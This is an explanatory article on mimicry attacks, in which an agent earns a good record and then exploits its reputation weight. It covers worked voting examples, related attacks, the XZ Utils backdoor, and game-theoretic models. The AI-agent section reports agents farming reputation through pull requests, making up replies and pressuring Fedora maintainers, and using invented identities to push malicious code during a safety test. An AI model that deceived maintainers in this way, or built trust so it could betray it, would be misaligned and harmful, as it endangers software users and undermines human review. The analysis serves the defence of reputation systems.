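# Mimicry attacks on reputation-weighted aggregation: how agents earn credibility and then exploit it

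## What is a mimicry attack on a reputation-weighted system?

A mimicry attack cheats a system that gives more weight to participants with a good record. In the build phase, the attacker behaves honestly, imitating a credible participant until its contributions carry a large weight. In the exploitation phase that follows, it uses that weight to deceive. Some attackers leave after going through both phases once, while others start over.

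Mimicry attacks target systems that rely on a reputation score, a number that summarises a participant's past behaviour and is used to predict its future behaviour. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) states that auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to introduce such scores. Computer scientists have since proposed them for peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' machines exchange files or relay traffic without a central authority, and for tasks such as spotting good contributions to Wikipedia. Reputation-weighted aggregation combines many contributions into one result and weights each contribution by its author's score. The contributions may be ratings of a seller, updates to a shared machine-learning model, or answers from a team of language model agents.

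Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. A mimic's score is very inaccurate by that standard, even though every entry in the record it is based on may be true.

### The loop

Every reputation-weighted system runs the same loop. Participants vote, rate something or send an estimate, and the system combines these contributions using its current weights. Later, it receives outcome feedback, which is information about whether each contribution was right or honest. This feedback may come from people, as with a buyer's rating, or from automatic observation, as when a machine detects that its neighbour has failed to forward a message. The system then updates the participants' reputation scores, which set the weights for the next round.

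The order of these steps creates the weakness. Each round's weights come only from earlier rounds, so an agent that changes its behaviour still votes in that round with the weight its old behaviour earned. No update rule can prevent this in the first round, but a rule can change how much the agent's vote counts and how many more rounds the advantage lasts.

When a question has two possible answers, a reputation-weighted system usually takes a weighted vote. It adds up the weights of the agents who chose each answer and returns the answer with the larger total. If agent i votes vᵢ = +1 or −1 with weight wᵢ, the result is the sign of Σ wᵢvᵢ.

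The simplest score to use in such a vote is the plain average, s/(s+f), for an agent with s successes and f failures. It is unreliable on short records, since a single lucky success gives a new agent a perfect score. The Beta score, (s+1)/(s+f+2), starts every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer scores 1/2 until results come in. Jøsang and Ismail derived it as the mean of the Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain an unknown probability remains after a number of yes-or-no observations. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10.

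Both of these scores ignore the order of events, whereas an exponential average gives recent results more weight. After each task, the new score equals λ times the old score plus (1 − λ) times the latest result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the forgetting factor. With λ at 0.9, an agent that holds a score of 1 and starts lying drops to 0.9 after one lie and to 0.59 after five. Jøsang and Ismail build the same idea into the Beta score by multiplying the old counts by λ before they add the newest result. CORE, a 2002 system for wireless networks that Hoffman and colleagues review, instead gives older observations more weight than recent ones, so that an occasional lapse lowers a node's score only slightly. This also helps a mimic, because its early good behavior counts for more than its later lies.

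ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) explain that the Beta score assumes each participant has one fixed probability of success, which can be estimated from its record. A mimic has a different probability in each phase, so its record from the build phase gives an excellent estimate of its probability in that phase, but not of its probability once it starts to exploit its reputation.

### Ten agents, twenty tasks

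Suppose ten agents have each answered 20 two-choice questions. Seven are honest, and each was right 12 times, which gives a Beta score of 13/22, or 0.59. The other three are mimics who were right all 20 times and score 21/22, or 0.95. On the next question, the mimics all give the wrong answer and the honest agents all give the right one.

If each agent's weight equals its score, the honest agents have a total weight of 7 × 13/22 = 4.14 and the mimics have 3 × 21/22 = 2.86, so the right answer wins.

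When honest voters err independently and neither answer is more likely beforehand, the best possible rule instead weights each voter by the log-odds of its being right, ln(p/(1−p)) for a voter with accuracy p. By Bayes' rule, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1−p), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the Beta score is used as p, an honest agent gets a weight of ln(13/9) = 0.37 and a mimic gets ln(21) = 3.04, so the mimics now win, 9.13 to 2.57. The three mimics' votes combine to give odds of 9,261 to 1 for the false answer, while the honest votes give about 13 to 1 for the true one.

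If the system learns the right answer after every task and updates all ten scores, and everyone keeps voting as before, the mimics capture four tasks in a row and lose the fifth.

| Task in the exploitation phase | Mimics' total weight | Honest agents' total weight | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.13 | 2.57 | false |
| 2 | 7.05 | 3.09 | false |
| 3 | 5.84 | 3.58 | false |
| 4 | 4.97 | 4.03 | false |
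| 5 | 4.31 | 4.45 | true |

A single mimic would have won the vote on the opening task, because its weight of 3.04 exceeds the seven honest agents' combined weight of 2.57. It would have lost the next vote by 2.35 to 3.09.

The records are the same under both rules, so the choice of weights determines how exposed the group is. A mimic counts for 1.6 honest agents when weights equal scores, and for more than eight when weights are log-odds. A weight equal to the score also can't exceed 1, whereas the log-odds weight after n straight successes is ln(n+1), which grows slowly but without limit and reaches 5.3 after 200 successes. If the designers had put the plain average into the log-odds formula, a perfect record would have earned infinite weight, and a single agent with that record would have decided every result until its first mistake.

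However, flatter weights can also lead the group to overrule real experts. If the three had been experts with the same 20 out of 20, the log-odds rule would have been right to side with them against seven agents who do only somewhat better than a coin flip, and the rule with weights equal to scores would have overruled them. The record is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses nothing else can protect the group from mimics only to the extent that it also ignores experts.

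The flatter weights, which equal the agents' scores, are not safe either. The example has all seven honest agents answer correctly. If their errors are independent, agents with 60 per cent accuracy all do so on fewer than 3 per cent of tasks. At least two of the seven are wrong on 84 per cent of tasks, and two errors are enough for the mimics to win the vote, 4.05 to 2.95. Part of this harm comes from having three liars among ten agents. With one vote each, the false answer would win 58 per cent of the time and tie another 26 per cent. Weights equal to scores raise the mimics' success rate on their first lie to 84 per cent, and log-odds weights raise it to 100 per cent.

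The mimics would also capture more than four tasks if feedback were slow or not independent. If each verdict arrived ten tasks later, they would capture fourteen. This delay between an act and its effect on the score is called reputation lag. Some systems have no outside source of truth and credit whoever agreed with the combined answer. In such a system, the mimics' lies would count as successes, so they would win the next vote 9.27 to 1.84 and their lead would keep growing.

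To earn more weight than the honest agents, a mimic must know more than they do or collect its successes where success is easy. An attacker that can get only 12 out of 20 answers right, like everybody else, earns the same weight as they do and gains no advantage from the build phase. Marketplaces often offer easy successes through what Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, calls value imbalance. Ratings there usually ignore the value of a sale, so a seller can build a good reputation on small sales and cheat on large ones. Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, address this by making each gain or loss of reputation proportional to the size of the transaction.

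### One idea under many names

Researchers studying marketplaces, wireless networks and file sharing have described this attack under different names, but the idea is much the same.

*On-off attack* is a common name, in work on trust between networked devices, for switching between honest and dishonest behaviour, once or repeatedly. Much of that work concerns ad hoc networks, in which devices relay one another's messages without fixed infrastructure. *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006) reports simulations of attacks on trust scores in such networks. In the repeated version, as described in eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Attacks and Defences*, the attacker works out how long the system retains a record of behaviour, misbehaves, and then behaves well until the bad episode has faded from that record. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model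 for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reserves the term for unpredictable switching. It separately lists an "opportunistic-service attack", in which the attacker serves well when its own score falls and badly once the score has recovered.

*Oscillation attack*, or *strategic oscillation*, is a less settled term. Hoffman and colleagues, who take it from a 2005 paper by Srivatsa and co-authors, use it for a coalition that splits into teams. While one team cheats, the other behaves well, which raises its own scores and slows the decline of the cheating team's scores. The teams swap roles when the cheating team's reputation is too low to be useful. In *ReDS* (2012), a study of distributed hash tables (the shared directories that peer-to-peer networks use to find data), all of the attacker's nodes instead turn malicious at the same moment, because the attacker is most likely to corrupt a lookup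 when they act together.

*ReDS* also argues that oscillation can do only limited damage, because the attacker must either forgo attacks while it rebuilds its score or accept a low score and receive few lookups to attack. This argument is sound when all chances to attack are worth about the same. It is much weaker when a few decisions matter far more than the rest, because the attacker can rebuild its score on the decisions that hardly matter.

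*Sleeper agent* usually means an attacker who behaves well and then switches once to misbehaving. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), which proposes a way to trace computer chips from maker to user, simulates such agents. They behaved well for 500,000 transactions, then misbehaved for another 500,000 at one of two levels, with defect probabilities of 0.15 and 0.2 per cent. Their final reputation was roughly what it would have been had they misbehaved from the start, and the paper concludes that the switch brings no long-term advantage. But a mimic profits while its score is still falling, and a comparison of final scores leaves out that period.

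Mimicry attacks go by several other names. A *traitor* is a peer-to-peer node that behaves honestly at first and then misbehaves. The *con-man attack* repeats a short cycle of cooperation and betrayal. *Reputation milking* is the economic version, in which a firm or seller uses up its good reputation for profit. In a *camouflage attack*, a rater or adviser gives a number of honest ratings and then lies. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2013) addresses dishonest advisers in online marketplaces. Designers had claimed that their filters against unfair ratings were highly effective, but later critics argued that cleverer attacks could get past them.

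The term "mimicry" comes from He, Feng and colleagues (2026), whose *Credibility Governance* proposes a mechanism that weights agents by their track record. They define "adaptive mimicry attacks" as attacks in which agents alternate between truth and deception to build credibility and exploit it at critical moments. They list these attacks among the threats they had not yet tested.

### Sybil attacks, whitewashing and other neighbours

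Hoffman and colleagues sort attacks on reputation systems into five classes. Self-promoting attackers inflate their own scores. Slanderers submit false reports to lower the scores of others. Whitewashers abuse the system, let their reputation sink, and use some flaw to restore it. Orchestrated attacks combine several of these strategies, and denial-of-service attacks stop the system from calculating or distributing scores. Mimicry has no class of its own; the survey places traitors under whitewashing and role-swapping teams under orchestrated attacks.

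That arrangement hides whether an attack relies on false feedback. Slander and most self-promotion add false feedback, so the score misrepresents what happened. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend signed proof that a transaction took place and checks on where each piece of feedback came from. These measures do not stop a pure mimic, who does not falsify feedback. In the ten-agent example, every recorded result is correct, so even a perfect audit would find no errors.

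A Sybil attack, in which one party acts through many identities, adds voters rather than increasing the weight of each vote as mimicry does. A fresh identity has a Beta score of 1/2. If weights equal scores, nine fresh identities have a combined weight of 4.5 and outvote the seven honest agents of the example without any build phase. Under log-odds weights, a score of 1/2 has zero weight, so fresh identities have no effect however many there are. Log-odds weights are therefore stronger against newcomers but weaker against mimics, and a designer who flattens the weights to contain mimics needs another way to keep newcomers out. An attacker can also combine the two methods. The three mimics could all belong to one party, which would then have to do the honest work of the build phase for each identity.

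Whitewashing usually means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Writers often confuse it with mimicry because one naturally follows the other. In eCampusOntario's account of whitewashing, a seller builds a reputation through many small transactions, takes the money on one huge transaction, leaves, and comes back under another name. Only the return under a new name is whitewashing. Entry fees and permanent identities, remedies reviewed by Such, make that return expensive or impossible. But they don't prevent the first betrayal, and a mimic that rebuilds its reputation through honest work under its old name doesn't need a new one.

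In collusion, several participants coordinate to manipulate reputations. Its standard forms are ballot stuffing, where a group praises one of its members with false ratings, and bad-mouthing, where a group disparages a victim. Mimics may coordinate their lies, as the three in the example do, but a mimic can also succeed alone, like the one who outvotes seven honest agents. Real frauds can combine collusion and mimicry. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other favourably.

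Discrimination is easier to confuse with mimicry, because in both the ratings are truthful and the behaviour varies. In discrimination, however, the behaviour varies between partners rather than over time. For example, a seller treats most buyers well and a few badly, and keeps a good average throughout.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) models an attack's timing separately from its method. The simulated attacker divides its resources among a Sybil farm, a collusion ring, a flood of generated papers, coordinated assessments and honest activity, which is included because an attacker may mix manipulation with genuine contributions. Separate settings control when the attack starts, how long it lasts and when it switches on and off, so the attacker can use any of these methods on an oscillating schedule.

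## Where has this happened in practice?

The clearest documented mimicry attack is the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, in which a contributor did more than two years of useful work on a software project and then hid malicious code in it. Online markets offer older and more numerous examples of people abusing trust they had earned, but it is harder to tell whether they planned to do so from the start.

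### Sellers who leave eBay

Buyers on eBay rate sellers, who build up a record over months or years of sales. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled a panel of sellers' histories and found that, just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

A mimic would leave this pattern, because a seller who has decided to quit can take a last round of payments and ship nothing, and the complaints then arrive at the end of the record. But other results in the same paper suggest a slower and less deliberate decline. When a seller got a first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first, and sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu explain this with a model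 in which a seller puts in less effort once the first complaint has damaged their reputation, so the seller may not have been planning to cheat while earning good ratings.

Chance alone could also produce the pattern. Suppose every seller is honest, one sale in a hundred goes wrong by accident, and each seller quits after the first complaint. Every record would then end with a negative rating, and the last few sales would look far worse than average, even though no seller's behaviour had changed.

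The earlier version also describes a cheap build phase that it calls buying a reputation, where a user collects favourable feedback through purchases before starting to sell. Paying promptly for small items is weak evidence that someone will ship expensive ones.

eBay's score combines the ratings of many buyers, but it doesn't give a buyer with a better record a larger say. The cheating seller is the person being rated, and betrays buyers one sale at a time.

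### Darknet markets that keep the deposits

A darknet market is a website where vendors sell mostly illegal goods and which people reach through anonymising software such as Tor. The operators often hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive, so both buyers and vendors have to trust them with money. In an exit scam, the operators close the site without notice and keep the money it holds.

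Empire Market, a leading darknet market operating since 2018, went offline on 23 August 2020. Cryptonewz's *Biggest Darknet Market Allegedly Exit Scams USD 30M In Crypto* puts the loss at 2,638 bitcoin, then worth close to $30 million, and the number of users at about 1.3 million. Many users first blamed an attack that had been flooding the site with traffic for days. According to the security company ReliaQuest, vendors complained that they could not reach the site or withdraw their funds, while a moderator asked people not to spread rumours. Users concluded it was an exit scam mainly because neither the operators nor the police offered another explanation.

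However, a market's unexplained disappearance is weak evidence of an exit scam. Monopoly Market opened in summer 2019 and had disappeared by January 2022, and Synack's *Criminals robbing criminals* asked whether its operators had run off too. In fact, German authorities had seized the market's infrastructure in December 2021, as Europol announced in May 2023.

The build phase in this trade can be short. These markets often last only months, according to CPO Magazine's report on a study by the security firm Digital Shadows. BitBazaar opened in mid-2019 and quickly became popular because it offered escrow auctions and a forum for tracking reputations, and because two larger markets had just closed. Police had seized Berlusconi Market, and the owners of Apollon had carried out an exit scam. Customers who have lost their usual market need somewhere to trade, so a new operator can attract them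 without much of a track record.

The markets' rating systems scored vendors. They gave no protection against the operators, whom everyone had to trust directly.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that many Linux systems include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for more than a decade when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch on 29 October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that Collin accepted more and more of Tan's work during 2022, and in June described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of December, Tan could change the code directly. On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

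Most of Tan's work before that date was real, and much of it was easy. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined the project's 1,020 commits (recorded changes to its files), its mailing list and its activity on GitHub, which hosted the code. Tan's largest contributions were to documentation and translations, probably using automatic translation tools. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced new releases. Only eight commits were malicious. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of Tan's legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the source code. This resembles value imbalance in a marketplace, since low-risk chores helped Tan earn the right to publish software that the security of remote logins depended on.

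Honest work alone may not have been enough. Between April and June 2022, senders using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens repeatedly emailed Collin to complain about slow progress and urge him to hand over the project. He replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that his health had limited what he could do. The *Timeline* describes both senders as probably fake identities, because many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts. If Tan was behind them, the build phase combined mimicry with a small Sybil attack.

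The position also gave Tan, the mimic, influence over warnings of problems in XZ, which are part of the loop's outcome feedback. In March 2023, Tan arranged for Google's automated bug-testing service to send Tan its reports on XZ. When testers at Red Hat, a Linux company, noticed errors caused by the backdoor a year later, Tan published a misleading fix and then quietly replaced the faulty files.

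Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer from outside the project, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processing power. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, says he first suspected Debian's own copy of the package and then found that the original was compromised. He published the warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after Tan added the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux report that the malicious release never got beyond testing and that they know of no case of anyone using it.

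The program's behaviour therefore revealed the attack. Tan's record had odd features, such as rapidly growing expertise and an unusual amount of time invested, but Przymus and Durieux point out that keen and skilled newcomers often look the same.

Collin trusted Tan and gave Tan the power to publish a release alone, without a vote, so no number of honest contributors could have overruled the decision.

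### AI agents on code platforms

Przymus and Durieux warned that language models could make this kind of record easier to build. People were already inflating their records by hand. Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, reported an Open Source Security Foundation warning about users who added activity to closed discussions. In 2026, an AI agent built a record by getting its code accepted.

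CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB, and offered to contribute. As proof of competence, it cited at least six merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the account had opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks, and that well-known projects such as Nx had merged some without knowing that the author was an AI.

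Lawson works for Socket, which sells protection against malicious software packages. Socket called the activity "reputation farming" and warned that it could prepare the way for future attacks. But a copy of the CSO article on longform.social says that the agent's contributions were not malicious and had passed human review. The agent was also advertising paid help with setting up OpenClaw, which is reason enough to build an impressive profile. The reports show that the agent built a record quickly, but they don't show that it abused the trust it gained.

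Many people have similar motives. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, observes that recruiters look at GitHub profiles and suspects that many AI-written contributions are meant to impress them. AI authorship is also too common to single anyone out. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80 per cent of pull requests to his terminal emulator involve AI.

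In a second incident, an agent used trust it had not earned. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, found that an agent had been acting through an existing contributor's account. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* describes how it reassigned bug reports, made up unhelpful replies and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, the Fedora installer. Williamson wrote on the Fedora mailing list that its machine-written justifications had "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The code was included in a release on 26 May and removed on 2 June (The Context, 2026). It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the account's owner said someone had compromised his credentials. If so, someone misused his reputation, and the bad code may have resulted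 from incompetence rather than sabotage.

In a third case, the deception is clear but the build phase is missing. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a finding that the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026. During a test with internet access, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used invented identities to try to get a real developer to accept malicious code. One invented account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for another's code. The timeline described by Willison (2026) covers 34.5 hours. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) credits a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with exposing the attempt. The maintainer refused the code, according to *Mythos Created Fake Identities to Push Malicious Code*.

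There is evidence of an agent building a record and of an agent deceiving a maintainer, but not of an agent building a record in order to deceive a maintainer. In all three cases the agents had to win over individual maintainers, and there was no weighted vote.

### What agent reputation registries record

Maintainers judge a contributor's record by eye, but ERC-8004, a standard for reputation on blockchains, publishes ratings of AI agents that other software can read before it hires or pays one. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

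| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents rated | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

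Based on these percentages, only about 900 of the 155,300 records, or 0.6 per cent, came with any evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The registry doesn't check this evidence, so it is only a declaration. Reviewers might also have paid for a service without declaring it. Xiong and colleagues tested this on Base and found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that such payments normally require.

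Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when the reviewers' wallets traced back to the same original source of money. A shared source is good reason for suspicion but not proof, since one company may fund wallets for many separate customers. They also saw groups of linked reviewers work through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

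Moving a score costs almost nothing. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of the ratings that the reader selects. If an agent has n ratings averaging m on a scale capped at 100, an attacker who wants to raise the average to a threshold τ needs n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. For 20 ratings averaging 85 and a threshold of 90, the attacker needs ten. But few agents have that many ratings, and the median agent needs only one perfect rating. That costs less than half a cent on Base or BNB Smart Chain and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. In fact, the registry sets no practical limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

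At these prices, a mimicry attack would be a waste of effort, because an agent can buy a high score for less than it would cost to do honest work. The study is therefore evidence of Sybil-style manipulation, and it did not examine whether anyone lost money as a result. The registry's ratings also couldn't reveal much about a mimic, because ratings with no link to a job can't show that an agent did its early jobs well and its later ones badly.

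This could change as the registry improves. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. That would make invented ratings more expensive, but a mimic that did real jobs during its build phase would still meet the requirement. The standard also relies on others to build systems that score reviewers, though Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet. Camouflage attacks become possible once reviewers with good records count for more.

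Other work also suggests that agents have joined the system but barely use it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations and little activity. ERC-8004 also has a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes that registry as not yet meaningfully populated.

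### Undiscovered attacks and unproven plans

The XZ Utils case shows that an attacker will do years of honest work to gain trust, and that people who work closely with a mimic may notice nothing wrong. It doesn't show how common such attacks are. People notice an exit scam when the money disappears, and the XZ backdoor was found because it slowed down logins. A mimic who lied once, at a decisive moment, and then went back to honest work could pass for someone who had made a mistake. Known cases therefore probably over-represent attackers who were greedy, clumsy or unlucky. There is also no comparison group, because nobody has counted the volunteers whose records looked like Tan's but who never betrayed anyone.

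Proving that someone eventually deceived people also doesn't prove that they planned to from the start. Empire's operators may have intended to run an ordinary criminal business until the attacks on their site made leaving more attractive. Even for XZ, the hidden code proves intent only in 2024. The emails pressuring Collin in 2022 are the best evidence of an earlier plan, but their value as evidence depends on who wrote them.

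The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these cases is a documented example of a mimic using earned weight to outvote an honest majority, as in the ten-agent example. eBay and ERC-8004 combine many ratings, but neither gives a rater more weight for having a good record. The darknet operators and Tan each held a position that let them act alone. The evidence for that form of the attack comes from models and experiments.

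## When does it pay to betray earned trust, and what removes the profit?

Betraying earned trust is profitable when it earns the participant more than staying honest would. Suppose good standing earns a participant 1 per period, and a payoff in the next period is worth 0.95 of the same payoff now. This discount factor can reflect impatience or a 5 per cent chance each period that the system will close. Staying honest for ever is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a betrayal that ends the relationship is profitable only if it yields more than 20.

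A betrayer who can return under a new name loses much less. Suppose it earns nothing at first but is back in full standing ten periods after the betrayal. It gives up only ten periods' income, worth 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 8.03, so the threshold falls to about 8. In general, if standing earns v per period, the discount factor is δ and recovery takes k periods, betrayal pays when the gain G satisfies

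G > v(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

The threshold is the same whether an attacker plans to betray once or to repeat the cycle forever, because the attacker faces the same choice each time it regains full standing.

Patience is a weak safeguard when agents can easily get new names. Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the threshold for permanent exclusion from 20 to 100, but the threshold for a ten-period exclusion rises only from 8.0 to 9.6. If the new name earns half pay while it rebuilds trust, the ten-period threshold at δ = 0.95 drops from 8.0 to 4.5.

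If G never changed, an attacker would betray immediately or never. But G usually grows with standing, because a newcomer has little weight to misuse, so it makes sense for an attacker to build trust first.

### A known last period and uneven stakes

The answer changes if everyone knows when the relationship will end. Suppose an attacker can gain 12 from a betrayal. Waiting one more period before betraying is worth 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4, which is more than 12, so the attacker waits until the last period. The attacker then betrays, because betrayal yields 12 and honesty yields only 1. The same holds for any gain between 1 and 20.

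The other participants can work this out too, so they won't trust a known opportunist in the last period. The second-to-last period then becomes its last chance to betray them, so they won't trust it then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Yet people in long but finite relationships do trust each other. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain this by adding a small amount of doubt about the other side's payoffs. If the others think an opportunist might be honest by nature, it has a reason to act honestly. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, notes that in finite models of this kind the imitation lasts until near the end. A fixed closing date, or a seller's private decision to retire, therefore weakens every safeguard that relies on future income.

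Uneven stakes matter even when the relationship has no end date. Suppose betrayal gains 3 on an ordinary task and 40 on one task in fifty, which arrives at random. An attacker can stay honest on ordinary tasks and betray on the big one. The average gain from betrayal is only 3.7, far below the 20 that continuing in good standing is worth to an honest participant, so a designer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the system was safe. Continuing is worth 25.5 to the attacker, which gives a mimic waiting for a big task more reason than an honest participant to keep its record clean.

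### Sobel's hidden enemy

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this kind of waiting. A listener must decide whether to trust an adviser who knows the truth and may be either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can learn which only from the adviser's conduct. An enemy therefore gives accurate and useful information for a while to make its later advice more influential, then deceives the listener when the stakes are high enough.

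A two-round example shows when an enemy adviser switches from earning trust to betraying it. The truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the listener tries to pick a number as close to it as possible. The listener's loss is the stake times the squared error, and an enemy gains whatever the listener loses. The listener is 90 per cent sure that the adviser is a friend.

In the last round an enemy always lies, so it says "1" when the truth is 0. A listener who is still 90 per cent confident in the adviser then picks 0.9 and loses 0.81 of the stake. If the listener had already caught the adviser lying, they would ignore the advice, pick 0.5 and lose 0.25. A clean record is therefore worth the difference, 0.56 of the final stake, to an enemy.

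If the listener expects even an enemy to tell the truth in the opening round, an enemy who lies then gains that round's full stake. Telling the truth is better when 0.56 of the final stake exceeds the opening stake, so the final decision must be at least 1.8 times as important as the opening one. If it is less than about 1.07 times as important, an enemy lies in the opening round. Between those ratios, an enemy chooses randomly between lying and telling the truth, so each truthful answer makes the listener more confident, but not certain, that the speaker is a friend.

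So a listener learns little about an adviser from truthful advice on small matters when everyone can see a much larger decision coming. In the example, if the final stake is twice as large, both types tell the truth in the opening round and the listener's confidence does not change, though a score that counts the true answer as a success would go up.

### Lies that look like honest mistakes

When an adviser knows the truth exactly, one piece of wrong advice proves that it lied. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to advisers who, like real experts, sometimes make honest mistakes. The adviser is an insider or market guru with private but imperfect information about an asset. The public hears the announcement, trades on it and later sees how the asset performed. An opportunistic adviser can mislead the market and profit from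 the price movement. Because honest advisers are sometimes wrong too, the public can't be certain that a bad forecast was a lie, and the opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly.

Bayes' rule shows how well the noise hides betrayal. Suppose an honest adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, while an opportunist reverses a quarter of its forecasts. The opportunist is then right 65 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). A wrong forecast divides the odds that the adviser is honest by 0.35/0.20 = 1.75, and a right one multiplies them by 0.80/0.65 = 1.23. If the public starts out 90 per cent sure that the adviser is honest, one wrong forecast lowers that to 84 per cent, and three right ones then raise it to just above 90 per cent.

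The odds still drift downwards. With these numbers, confidence takes an average of about 36 forecasts to fall from 90 to 50 per cent, and the opportunist tells about nine lies in that time. Lies would be harder to hide if honest advisers were more accurate. If they were right 99 per cent of the time, an opportunist who lied as often would be wrong 25.5 per cent of the time, and a single wrong forecast would cut the odds by a factor of more than 25.

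Benabou and Laroque write that such manipulators are never fully found out. This is true at any given date, because the public's confidence in them never reaches zero, but it does approach zero over an unlimited future. Mailath and his co-authors, whose theorem comes next, credit Benabou and Laroque with showing that the adviser in their model eventually reveals its type.

### Why reputations fade

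*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves a general result about this fading. In its model, a long-lived player meets a sequence of short-lived players, each of whom plays once. The long-lived player is either committed to one course of action or a normal type that maximises its own payoff. The other players can't see its action, only a public signal that depends on the action but can take any value whichever action it chooses.

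Their example can be read as a shop that either works hard or slacks, and customers who each buy either a premium or a basic product.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Shop works hard | shop 2, customer 3 | shop 0, customer 2 |
| Shop slacks | shop 3, customer 0 | shop 1, customer 1 |

Slacking always earns the shop 1 more. If the game were played once, the shop would slack, the customer would buy basic, and each would earn 1. But suppose customers think the shop might be committed to hard work. An earlier theorem by Fudenberg and Levine implies that a sufficiently patient normal shop can then earn an average of nearly 2, measured from the start of the game.

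Cripps and colleagues show that this advantage is temporary. In every Nash equilibrium, if the shop is in fact normal, customers' belief that it is committed converges to zero with probability one. Play also converges towards an equilibrium of the game in which customers know what kind of shop it is.

To see why, suppose customers expected a normal shop to always work hard. Normal and committed shops would then produce the same signals, so a bad signal would not change anyone's opinion. But a shop whose reputation can't suffer has no reason to work hard. A normal shop must therefore slack at least some of the time, which makes its signals slightly different from a committed shop's, and over enough periods customers learn which type it is. The shop could prevent this by working hard every time, but late in the game each signal hardly moves beliefs, so a single lapse barely hurts its reputation,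 even though many lapses together reveal its type.

Under perfect monitoring, where everyone sees every action, a reputation can instead last permanently, because the shop risks being exposed and losing its good treatment if it deviates even once.

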